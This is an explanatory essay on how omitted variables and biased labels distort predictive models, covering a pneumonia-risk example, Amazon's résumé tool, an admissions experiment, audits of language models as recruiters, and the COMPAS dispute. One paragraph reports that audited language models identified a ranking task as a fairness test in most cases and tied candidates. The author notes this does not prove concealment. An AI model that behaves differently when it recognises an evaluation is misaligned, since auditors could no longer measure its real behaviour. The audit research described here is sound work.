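In an invented example, a pneumonia patient without asthma or intensive care has a 15% risk of death. Asthma adds 5 percentage points and intensive care subtracts 12. Hospitals give intensive care to 90% of asthma patients and 10% of others.

| | Risk without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share who receive it | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 8% | 90% | 9.2% |
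| No asthma | 15% | 3% | 10% | 13.8% |

The average risk of death is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.2% for asthma patients and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.8% for the others. A model without data on treatment can learn only these averages, so asthma appears to lower the risk by 4.6 points. The formula gives the same answer. The true effect of asthma is 5 points, the effect of intensive care, the missing variable, is −12 points, and the share receiving intensive care differs by 0.8 between the groups, so the slope is 5 − 12 × 0.8 = −4.6. Asthma would look protective whenever that difference in shares was more than 5/12, or about 42 percentage points.

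Now suppose the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. Asthma patients have a predicted risk of 9.2%, so the hospital sends them home, where their risk without intensive care is 20%. For every 1,000 asthma patients, expected deaths rise from 92 to 200. The hospital keeps the patients without asthma, although their risk without intensive care is only 15%.

The hospital would not find the problem through the usual checks. The model predicts that 9.2% of asthma patients will die, and 9.2% of those in the test data died, because they received the same care as the patients in the training data. The death labels are also correct. Retraining might not fix the problem, because a database of inpatients like the one from the 1990s would leave out people who died at home without being admitted.

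### Predicting an outcome and deciding on treatment

The average risk for asthma patients combines two risks:

average risk = (share with intensive care × 8%) + (share without it × 20%)

The model's 9.2% is correct as long as 90% of asthma patients receive intensive care. If that share falls to 60%, their average risk of death rises to 12.8%, although asthma is no more dangerous than before. If none receive intensive care, the average is 20%.

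Whether the model is good enough therefore depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices would want a model that includes the lower death rate among asthma patients, because it is forecasting outcomes under existing care. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen if the patient went home.

The researchers could not have used treatment as a feature, because a doctor uses the model before treatment begins. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, excluded later care from their model's inputs for this reason. During training, however, they had a neural network predict intensive care, length of stay and hospital costs as additional outcomes, to help it learn which patients were seriously ill.

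Treatment data can also mislead. Doctors usually give intensive care to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die despite it. If the records don't describe severity well, severity becomes the new omitted variable, and intensive care may look useless or even harmful.

The 2005 study improved on the earlier data by following 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. It also replaced death with a broader label, "dire outcome", which covered death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Under this label, an asthma patient would correctly count as high-risk if intensive care saved them from respiratory failure. But a patient would still count as low-risk if doctors sent them to intensive care as a precaution and they recovered without complications.

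The neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the model could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year.

However, 132 of the 394 patients had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how these patients would have done at home, and assume that their outcomes would have been the same. The published counts imply that three of the 132 had a dire outcome even with hospital care. If home treatment had caused three more dire outcomes, the rate among patients the model would send home would have been 2.0%, higher than the doctors' rate. Because the model selected people at very low risk, the assumption is more plausible for them than for a group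 with a 9% risk, but the promised savings still depend on it.

### Is this really a problem for predictions?

Omitted-variable bias is traditionally a problem in estimating causal effects. A statistician could object that a model built only to predict does not need the true effect of asthma, since the lower risk estimate is the best prediction the available features allow. The estimate also describes cause and effect correctly under existing care if asthma leads doctors to give more treatment and the treatment saves lives.

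Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, accept much of this. They write that causal explanations and interventions require knowledge of causes, but predictions do not always. They also distinguish between predicting an outcome accurately and showing that decisions based on the prediction will improve the outcome. The pneumonia project needed to show that such decisions would improve outcomes, because its model was meant to change where patients received treatment.

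The objection also leaves out differences in error between groups, which can occur even if nobody acts on the prediction. Suppose 80% of the asthma patients in the example live near a large hospital and all get intensive care. The other 20% live in remote areas, and only half of them get it. The risk is 8% for patients near the hospital and 14% for those in remote areas, so the average is still 9.2%. A model without data on treatment or location predicts 9.2% for everyone with asthma, which is right on average but 4.8 percentage points too low for patients in remote areas. If one ethnic group lives mostly in those areas, this error mainly affects that group.

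Checking the model's calibration by area would reveal this error, because more patients from remote areas die than the model predicts. But it cannot show the danger of sending asthma patients home, because nobody has tried that yet.

Adding the missing variable does not always help the disadvantaged group. Mukundan and colleagues describe a university that predicts students' performance from test scores but has no data on the quality of their schools. Better schools raise both test scores and later performance, so the slope on test scores is too high. The university might then treat a low score as a sign of limited ability, even though it partly reflects a low-quality school.

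But in this model, students from poor schools do worse at university, on average, than students from good schools with the same test scores. Adding school quality would make the predictions more accurate and lower them for students from poor schools. The university would instead have to use school quality to judge what a student could achieve with better teaching. The missing variable causes the statistical distortion, but the inequality between schools is a historical bias, which correcting the slope does not remove.

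Models can also use group membership in place of a missing variable, such as gender in place of unrecorded qualifications in hiring. In audits of lenders, the effect of credit scores missing from the data can look like discrimination.

The subscription model that Mehrabi and colleagues describe failed because a cheaper competitor appeared. Before then, no customer had that alternative, so the missing variable was constant, had no covariance with any feature and could not distort the slopes. The asthma slope, in contrast, was distorted from the start, and using the model would cause the change that made its predictions fail.

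### What editing and flexible models can repair

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a model that treats asthma as protective. The invented example, in which half the patients have asthma for simplicity, shows the limits of each.

- The developers could delete the asthma feature. The model would then predict the overall average of 11.5% for everyone. This is above the 10% cutoff, so asthma patients would stay in hospital, but it is still far below their 20% risk at home. In real data, wheezing or chronic lung disease could also stand in for asthma. Caruana's later account says that removing such variables does not solve the problem.
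- They could change the weight on asthma by hand. The right value here is +5 points, but the data without treatment records cannot supply it, so a doctor has to estimate it.
- They could remove asthma patients from the training data. The model would then have no basis for judging such patients, and the hospital would need to leave those decisions to doctors.
- They could record every asthma patient as having died. The model would then rate them as high-risk, but its predictions for them would no longer be estimates of the chance of death.

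Editing the weight is the most attractive of these options if the developers can read the model, because it leaves the other patients' data unchanged and makes the assumption visible. But it works only for patterns that someone recognises as implausible. The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted what doctors believed. If a missing variable made a harmless condition look slightly more dangerous, people might never notice.

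A more flexible model cannot recover the missing treatment data. It can learn patterns that a simple weighted sum would miss, such as that risk rises steeply with age after 66, or that cancer matters more in younger patients. But without treatment data, even a perfect model would still learn 9.2% and 13.8%, and adding more patients of the same kind would only make those figures more precise.

### Estimating how bad the omission could be

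When analysts cannot measure a missing variable, they can ask how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. This is sensitivity analysis. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the omitted-variable formula so that analysts can do this with flexible machine-learned models. In the simplest case they consider, the size of the bias cannot exceed:

√( R²Y × R²D / (1 − R²D) ) × S

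R²Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the missing variable explains. R²D is the corresponding share for the feature of interest, here asthma. S is a scale factor that analysts can calculate from the recorded data. It is smaller when the recorded features already explain much of the outcome, and larger when they explain much of the feature of interest.

This is an upper limit because omitting a strong variable does not always cause bias. It does so only if the resulting errors in predicting the outcome are correlated with those in predicting the feature. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a case where the missing variable explains all the remaining variation in both but causes no bias because the two sets of errors are uncorrelated.

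In the asthma example, S is about 0.64. Intensive care explains only 1.3% of the remaining variation in deaths, because whether a particular patient dies is mostly chance. It explains 64% of the variation in asthma, because a patient who received intensive care very likely has asthma. The table shows what an analyst would conclude by guessing the 1.3% correctly and trying different values in place of the 64%.

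| Assumed R²D | Largest possible bias | Possible effect of asthma |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 points | −8.2 to −1.0 points |
| 40% | 5.9 points | −10.5 to +1.3 points |
| 64% | 9.6 points | −14.2 to +5.0 points |

With the correct value, the range just reaches the true effect of +5. With an assumed value of 20%, the analysis appears to confirm the false conclusion that asthma protects patients. The method turns a judgement about the missing variable into a range for the effect, but Chernozhukov and colleagues make clear that the judgement has to come from outside the data.

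They suggest comparing the missing variable with recorded ones. An analyst might assume that treatment is no more closely related to asthma than wheezing is. That would be a poor assumption here. Doctors chose the treatment partly because of the asthma, so treatment could be more closely related to asthma than any recorded symptom is. Someone who knows how the hospital works could set this limit better than someone who has only the dataset.

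Even a well-chosen range would not show whether a particular patient can safely go home. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed testing the decision itself by giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial is more ethical than assigning patients at random, because doctors could overrule a dangerous recommendation. The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. An average result like that could still hide harm to a small group, so a trial would have to report results for asthma patients separately to detect the error that the rule-learning program exposed.

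## Hiring and admissions models trained on past human choices

The pneumonia records had correct labels, because hospitals know which patients died. A company that trains a model on its past hiring rarely has such a reliable record of who was good at the job. It knows whom its recruiters chose, and if they were prejudiced, the model learns their prejudice from the labels. The best-known example is a résumé-rating tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. A missing variable could also explain the tool's behaviour, which most people blame on biased hiring.

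### What Reuters learned about Amazon's tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project, describes a tool that gave job candidates one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, and tracked about 50,000 terms.

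By 2015 Amazon knew that its hiring tool was not rating men and women neutrally for software developer and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

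Amazon edited the models to ignore the gendered terms, but it could not rule out that they would use others. A more basic problem was that the tool often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon closed the project when the results looked almost random. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

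Amazon has published no technical account, so nobody outside the company knows how many women were in the data, how large the penalty was or how many of the 500 models applied it. The most important missing detail is the label the models learned to predict, which might have been whom Amazon hired, how recruiters rated people, or simply which résumés resembled earlier ones.

### Three diagnoses of the same facts

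When a hiring model discriminates against women, the usual explanation is biased past hiring. If recruiters turned away qualified women, words that appear on women's résumés would be correlated with rejection, and a model would learn to score résumés containing them lower. Goodman makes a related argument in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. A tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce, even if nobody rejected a woman unfairly.

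Barr and colleagues instead attribute the bias to too few female applicants in the training data. Whether that alone could cause the bias depends on what the models were trained to predict, which is unpublished. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" is then uncorrelated with being hired, so a model trained to predict hiring should not systematically penalise it. Having only 100 women makes the estimate of the word's effect less certain, but chance errors should help women in some of the 500 models and hurt them in others. If the models instead scored how closely a résumé resembled earlier ones, the word could lower a résumé's score just because it was rare.

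*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, offers omitted-variable bias as a third diagnosis. Suppose recruiters fairly preferred people who had worked on large software systems, and more of the male applicants had done so. If the models had no good measure of that experience, they would attribute part of its effect to gendered words, as the omitted-variable formula predicts. Women who had the experience would still lose points because of those words.

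Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. Amazon would need a better label if its recruiters were biased, more women's résumés if it had too few, or a measure of any quality it had wrongly left out. Deleting the word "women's" provides none of these. Isley and colleagues say that the problems caused by label bias and omitted-variable bias are often indistinguishable in practice, so they ran an experiment with a known amount of label bias.

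### Adding a known bias to real applications

The researchers used 1,112 applications from the 2025–26 admissions round of a large master's programme in public policy. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored the applicants from 4 to 20, with most getting between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as correct, although they acknowledge that the officers could have been biased too.

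They then made a biased copy of the scores. On average, they added b points to each man's score and subtracted b points from each woman's, with some random variation. They tried values of b from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5, a man's biased score is on average 5 points higher than an equally good woman's.

To give the models numerical input, the researchers converted each application document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They then trained a regression to predict the biased scores from about 1,000 of these numbers and some structured data, but not the applicant's gender.

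To measure a model's bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application. They changed the name, pronouns, titles and other signals of gender, such as membership of a fraternity, and left the rest unchanged. The bias is the average prediction for the male versions minus the average for the female versions, so a positive number means the model favours men.

The researchers split this bias into two parts. When a model cannot see gender but can guess it from the text, its best prediction of the biased label is:

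prediction = predicted true score + b × P(man | text) − b × P(woman | text)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as:

prediction = predicted true score − b + 2b × P(man | text)

Changing an application from its female to its male version raised P(man | text) by 0.91 on average. The −b is the same for both versions and drops out when one subtracts them, which leaves:

**bias = bias with true labels + 2b × 0.91**

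With true labels, the bias was 0.64 points in favour of women (−0.64). At b = 2.5, the total is −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or about 3.9 points in favour of men. The measured bias closely followed this linear relationship. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score at that level of bias, almost no women would get in. Less qualified men would take the places of better qualified women, making the class weaker.

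The formula also shows how an audit could miss the problem. At b = 0.35 the two parts cancel out, so changing an applicant's apparent gender would have no average effect, even though women's labels would still be 0.7 points lower than those of equally good men.

### Why the model favoured women before anyone added bias

Isley and colleagues found no sign that the admissions officers favoured women, which would be the obvious explanation for the −0.64. When they compared men and women with similar qualifications on a long list of criteria, men scored 0.17 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). This comparison would not reveal a bias built into the criteria themselves, which came from the officers' own scoring guide.

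The researchers favor omission as the explanation. Suppose half of the women and a quarter of the men have done public service worth 2 points, and the embeddings don't record it. Women would then score half a point higher on average than men whose embeddings look equally good. The model would add that half point to any application that seemed to come from a woman, including those from women who had done no public service.

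The qualities missing from the data are unknown, but models that were also given detailed information on past academic performance showed almost no bias. This supports the explanation that omitted variables caused the bias, since a model with the right information should no longer use gender as a substitute for it.

The estimate is imprecise. The paper gives it as −0.64 ± 0.56 without defining the margin. If 0.56 is one standard error, the true value could easily be zero. If it is a 95% margin, the true value is probably negative but might be close to zero. The result shows that omission can plausibly produce this kind of bias, so omission remains a possible explanation for the bias in Amazon's tool, but the result does not show that it is the likelier one.

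### What blinding and other remedies achieved

The models in the experiment were already blind to gender in the usual sense, because they had no gender column. Leaving it out made no difference, because the embeddings predicted gender with an AUC of 99.6% (50% is chance).

The researchers next removed the signals, replacing names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they". The AUC fell only to 81.3%. The redacted model always passes the test comparing male and female versions, because redaction makes them identical. But it can still use subtler clues to mark down real women, so passing is little evidence of how it treats them. Amazon's editing of particular words had the same weakness.

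Another method removes everything in the embeddings that is correlated with gender. If it worked completely, men and women would be admitted in proportion to their numbers among applicants, which would be unfair to women if they were better qualified on average. In the experiment, the method left moderate bias and selected a weaker class than the expert criteria described below.

The researchers also tried averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each applicant. This makes the measured bias zero, but it also removes the model's original tilt towards women, which penalises women if the tilt was making up for missing information about their qualifications. Averaging generally did better than the other two methods, but it still admitted substantially fewer women, and a much less academically prepared class, than the expert criteria did.

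The researchers worked with admissions staff to define 396 expert criteria, such as grades in particular courses, work history and the strength of each recommendation. A language model scored every application on these criteria, and the regression used the scores instead of the embeddings. The AUC for gender fell to 61.7% and the measured bias was close to zero. At every level of b, this regression selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

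This fits the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, in which blinding corrected for a biased label when the features contained no information about group membership. The criteria nearly met that condition. When the researchers added the embeddings back to the criteria, the model fitted the biased labels better and the true scores worse. An admissions office that tested models only against its past decisions would therefore have chosen the less accurate model.

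The comparison somewhat favours the criteria, because the same officers supplied both the criteria and the scores used as ground truth. The researchers repeated the comparison with first-year grades in core quantitative courses, which are less open to this objection, and the criteria again selected stronger students. But only enrolled students had these grades, so this check leaves out everyone the programme rejected.

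The criteria also don't prevent a different kind of label bias. The researchers gave extra points to business, economics and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, and the model learned this unjustified reward because the criteria include an applicant's subject. Changing an applicant's apparent gender still had almost no effect, but the quality of the class fell as the reward grew, and eventually the class was worse than the one selected with embeddings. An employer whose recruiters overvalue a mostly male hobby would have the same problem if its criteria included hobbies.

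### Language models as recruiters

An employer can now use a general-purpose language model to judge candidates without training a model on its own records. Past human choices still influence these judgments because developers first train the language model on vast amounts of human writing. They then tune it on selected examples and ratings so that it follows instructions and social norms. Auditors usually test these models with résumés that differ only in details that signal the candidate's demographic group.

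In 2025, An and co-authors had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and another from 2025, in which Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to their hiring prompts and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to be fair did not remove these gaps.

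Later audits gave models different tasks. Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked 14 models whether to call a candidate, and its race test used 24,024 pairs of profiles per model. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo's *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked seven models from around 2023 whether to hire someone and what to pay them. Keita and colleagues asked for salary estimates. Wang, Shen and Thaler's *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) had models choose between two candidates in 177 occupations. Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) had five recent models rate, shortlist and rank people.

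| Audit | Question | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Call this candidate? | Men by 1.9 points, White names by 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues, models from 2024 on | Call this candidate? | Women by up to 5.8 points, Black names by up to 3.0 points, or nobody |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hire this candidate? | Women, who were 14% more likely to be hired |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | What pay? | Men, in five of the seven models |
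| Wang and colleagues, tuned models | Which of these two? | Women by 13%, Black candidates by 8%, people without a disability by 6% |
| Keita and colleagues | What salary? | Men, by 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate, shortlist or rank? | Nobody, after correction for the number of tests |

### Training text, tuning or the test itself

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they tuned their models after 2023, which reversed a preference for White and male names and later brought some models close to neutral. They did not test this explanation, and their only model from 2023 was GPT-3.5. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models from the same period mostly favoured hiring women, so the change between generations may be less consistent than it appears.

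*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also raises the possibility that safety training overcorrects. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. It notes that comparing a model before and after tuning could be a clean test, and two other teams have made that comparison.

Wang and colleagues compared ten such pairs. Their figures imply that tuning raised the advantage for women from about 3% to 13% and for Black candidates from about 2% to 10%, while the penalty for disability grew from about 3% to 8%. But before tuning, the models hardly responded to qualifications, so their small biases may only mean that they could not judge résumés. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns about this kind of false neutrality.

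Tuning also made every qualification count 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. The weight on being female or Black grew only slightly more, about fivefold. The weight on disability grew 2.5-fold, so disability mattered less relative to qualifications after tuning. Much of what Wang and colleagues call amplification could therefore come from models making firmer choices in general.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found smaller effects in *Monocultural Biases*. They also compared ten pairs, but they signalled race and gender through names, while Wang and colleagues stated them explicitly in the résumé. Tuning shifted choices towards Black and female candidates by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Excluding two unusual models eliminated the racial shift, and excluding one reduced the gender shift to 0.5 points. Tuning probably pushes models towards women and Black candidates, but the size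 of the shift seems to depend on the model and perhaps on how explicitly the résumé states the person's group.

Gerszberg and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the result depends on the test, because they asked the same models about both hiring and pay. The models were more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less money. Neither training text nor tuning can explain that reversal alone, since both were the same for each question. An employer who checked only hiring decisions would conclude that the models favoured women.

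The results also depend on how a résumé signals gender. Keita and colleagues described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", and also varied the names, titles and pronouns. When they tested the two kinds of signal separately, the male-coded words raised the salary estimate in every case. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter and in one of four acting as a senior expert. Part of the gap therefore comes from writing style, much as Amazon's tool favored résumés containing "executed" and "captured". *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found more generally that different signals of the same group lead to different results.

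The wording of a job advert can change how models score applicants. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), adverts with assertive language lowered women's scores, and adverts that stressed cooperation partly reversed the drop.

Models can also recognise that they are in an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical profiles under names that suggested different races, the models always ranked the candidates equally. When asked the purpose of the task, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also tied profiles that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, but a test that always produces a tie can't measure one either.

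The researchers mixed stronger and weaker profiles to disguise the test and still found no significant gap between groups. Being first on the list moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings, although that difference could be due to chance. For hiring, their data also rule out a ranking penalty against Black names as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid. Smaller effects remain possible, and the test used only 12 base profiles for each type of decision.

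Test design thus explains much of the disagreement about which groups the models favor, and tuning explains part of the tilt towards women and Black candidates. The evidence on the effect of training text is weaker because untuned models evaluate résumés so poorly.

The effect of tuning was more consistent for age. In eight of the ten pairs that Bone and colleagues tested, tuning made the model less favourable to older candidates, and the average drop was 3.6 percentage points. Intermediate versions of one model, Olmo, suggest that the change came mainly from training on example answers.

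A shared bias could matter more than one recruiter's prejudice, because a candidate whom one employer rejects can usually try another. Bone and colleagues counted the candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected. Tuning raised their share from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the tuned models agreed more about qualifications. After tuning, the share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, so older applicants would gain less by applying to another company that used a different model.

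## Predicting reoffending from arrest records

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which a statistical model calculates from details such as the defendant's age and criminal record. The judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so developers usually train the model to predict whether police will arrest the person again. Like a recruiter's opinion of a candidate, an arrest depends on human decisions, such as where police patrol and whom they stop, even though it seems more objective.

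All four biases can affect a score that predicts reoffending from arrest records. Past discrimination in housing, schooling and work has left some groups in conditions that can lead to more crime, which is historical bias. Police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others, which is measurement bias. Courts can observe reoffending only among people who are free to reoffend, so the data has few examples of defendants like those whom judges detain. This form of representation bias is called the selective labels problem. Judges also notice things that nobody records, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and the absence of these variables from the model can cause omitted-variable bias.

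### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from the American company Northpointe, now called Equivant. Staff complete a survey of more than 130 questions about the defendant, and the software returns a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending, and checked who had a new arrest within two years.

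| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, the share who had a medium or high score (the false positive rate) was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Among those with a new arrest, the share who had a low score (the false negative rate) was much higher for White defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

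Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant about the same for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with such scores were arrested again. Other critics of ProPublica found the score well calibrated. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants were arrested again, so COMPAS, if anything, slightly underestimated Black defendants' chance of rearrest.

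ProPublica answered that defendants see the score differently, especially those it wrongly marks as future criminals. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone, but a defendant who will not reoffend cares more about the chance of being rated high-risk anyway.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could be right about the numbers. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of people without a new arrest, 1 − p, gives:

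**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different rearrest rates (p), they can't also have the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). Suppose COMPAS had its overall PPV (61%) and overall FNR (37%) for both groups. Its FPR would still be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, only because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a new arrest. Chouldechova also found that raising the cutoff for a high-risk label left a significant imbalance.

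### The score is not the dataset

ProPublica published its data, which became one of the most widely used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers often train new models on it, and readers can easily mistake these models for COMPAS. In *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, for example, Lum and Johndrow (2016) trained a random forest to predict new arrests from age, sex and criminal record. The model gave Black defendants higher predictions even though race was not a feature. After Lum and Johndrow transformed the features to remove their association with race, the predictions were almost identical for the two groups. The AUC was 0.71 before the change and 0.72 after it, compared with the 0.70 that Northpointe had reported for COMPAS.

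This shows that a model can match COMPAS's accuracy on these records without a racial gap in its predictions. It reveals little about how COMPAS calculates its scores. The comparison also treats arrests as an accurate record of crime, so it can't show which model predicts crime better.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. This left 998 extra people in the dataset and raised the share with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rate did not change, because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate hardly changed, so ProPublica's main finding is still supported. However, correcting the mistake lowers the positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%, if the error rates stay at their overall values.

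*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds that the two-year window includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, although the score was supposed to help judges decide about the period before trial. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the data does not clearly show who was detained before trial. That makes it a poor dataset for studying selective labels.

### What the error rates mean if arrests are biased

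In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people who have just left prison. In each neighbourhood, 20% of them commit one new offence during the first year. Police make an arrest for 30% of the offences in the lightly policed neighbourhood and 60% in the heavily policed one.

| First year | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| People with a new arrest | 60 (6%) | 120 (12%) |
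| Reoffenders without an arrest | 140 | 80 |
| Everyone without an arrest | 940 | 880 |

As with the health-cost algorithm, a calibration check would miss the problem. A model that predicts 6% for one neighbourhood and 12% for the other matches the arrest records perfectly, although the true reoffending rate is 20% in both.

Error rates depend on the label too. If a model flags one of the 140 people in the lightly policed neighbourhood who reoffended but weren't arrested, an auditor who uses arrest records counts that correct prediction as a false positive. So neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's predictive values can show whether COMPAS predicted crime fairly.

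There is good reason to think that arrest records exaggerate drug offending by Black people, but the same can't be assumed for every crime. Lum and Johndrow cite figures showing that police arrested Black drug users at several times the rate of White drug users, although public health officials estimated that Black and White people used drugs at about the same rate.

Arrest patterns are different for violent crime. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The gap was largest for robbery (36% for White offenders and 19% for Black offenders) and small for murder and rape.

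Most of the gap came from geography. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area the rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's cases with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. The arrest rates in the two areas differ almost as much as those in the invented neighbourhoods, but here a model that used location to predict arrests for assault would tend to understate the risk in Memphis, where most offenders were Black.

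Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some police agencies may also leave unsolved crimes out of their reports, which would make their arrest rates look too high. The study covers only crimes that police know about.

COMPAS's general score covers both drug offences and assaults. Its label may therefore overstate Black defendants' reoffending for some crimes and understate it for others, and the Florida data does not show which error is larger. Restricting the label to violent crime, a common proposal, removes the errors from drug arrests but not the differences between cities. A model trained on violent-crime arrests could also severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because police made an arrest in only about a quarter of the recorded rapes.

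### When an extra feature makes a score worse

The usual advice to give a model every relevant feature and let it ignore those that don't help depends on the label being right, or at least on its errors being random. The pneumonia case shows the reason for the advice, since leaving out treatment made asthma look protective.

Suppose the model in the neighbourhood example has no other features. Without data on where people live, it predicts the average arrest rate of 9% for everyone. The table shows the average squared difference between its predictions and what happened, so lower values are better.

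| | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Without neighbourhood (9% for everyone) | 0.0819 | 0.1721 |
| With neighbourhood (6% and 12%) | 0.0810 | 0.1730 |

Adding neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crimes, by the same amount. The effect on decisions could be large, even though the differences look trivial. A judge who detained the higher-scoring half of these people would detain everyone from the heavily policed neighbourhood and nobody from the other. This would prevent no more crime than detaining half of them at random.

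Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when this happens in general. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that the developer might add. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, which is always so for a yes-or-no feature, leaving Z out improves predictions of Y whenever these two quantities have opposite signs:

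**Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X)**

The condition means that, among people who have the same other features, Z is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. This is sufficient for adding Z to do harm, but not necessary, since adding Z also does harm in the neighbourhood example, where Z has no relationship with crime.

Opposite signs arise easily once a model uses past arrests. To see this, we can follow the same 2,000 people into a second year. In this example, people who offended in the first year have a 50% chance of offending again and everyone else has a 12.5% chance, which keeps the overall rate at 20%. We then look only at people who had no arrest in the first year.

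| People without an arrest in year one | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Offended in year one anyway | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| Offend in year two | 18.1% | 15.9% |
| Have an arrest in year two | 5.4% | 9.5% |

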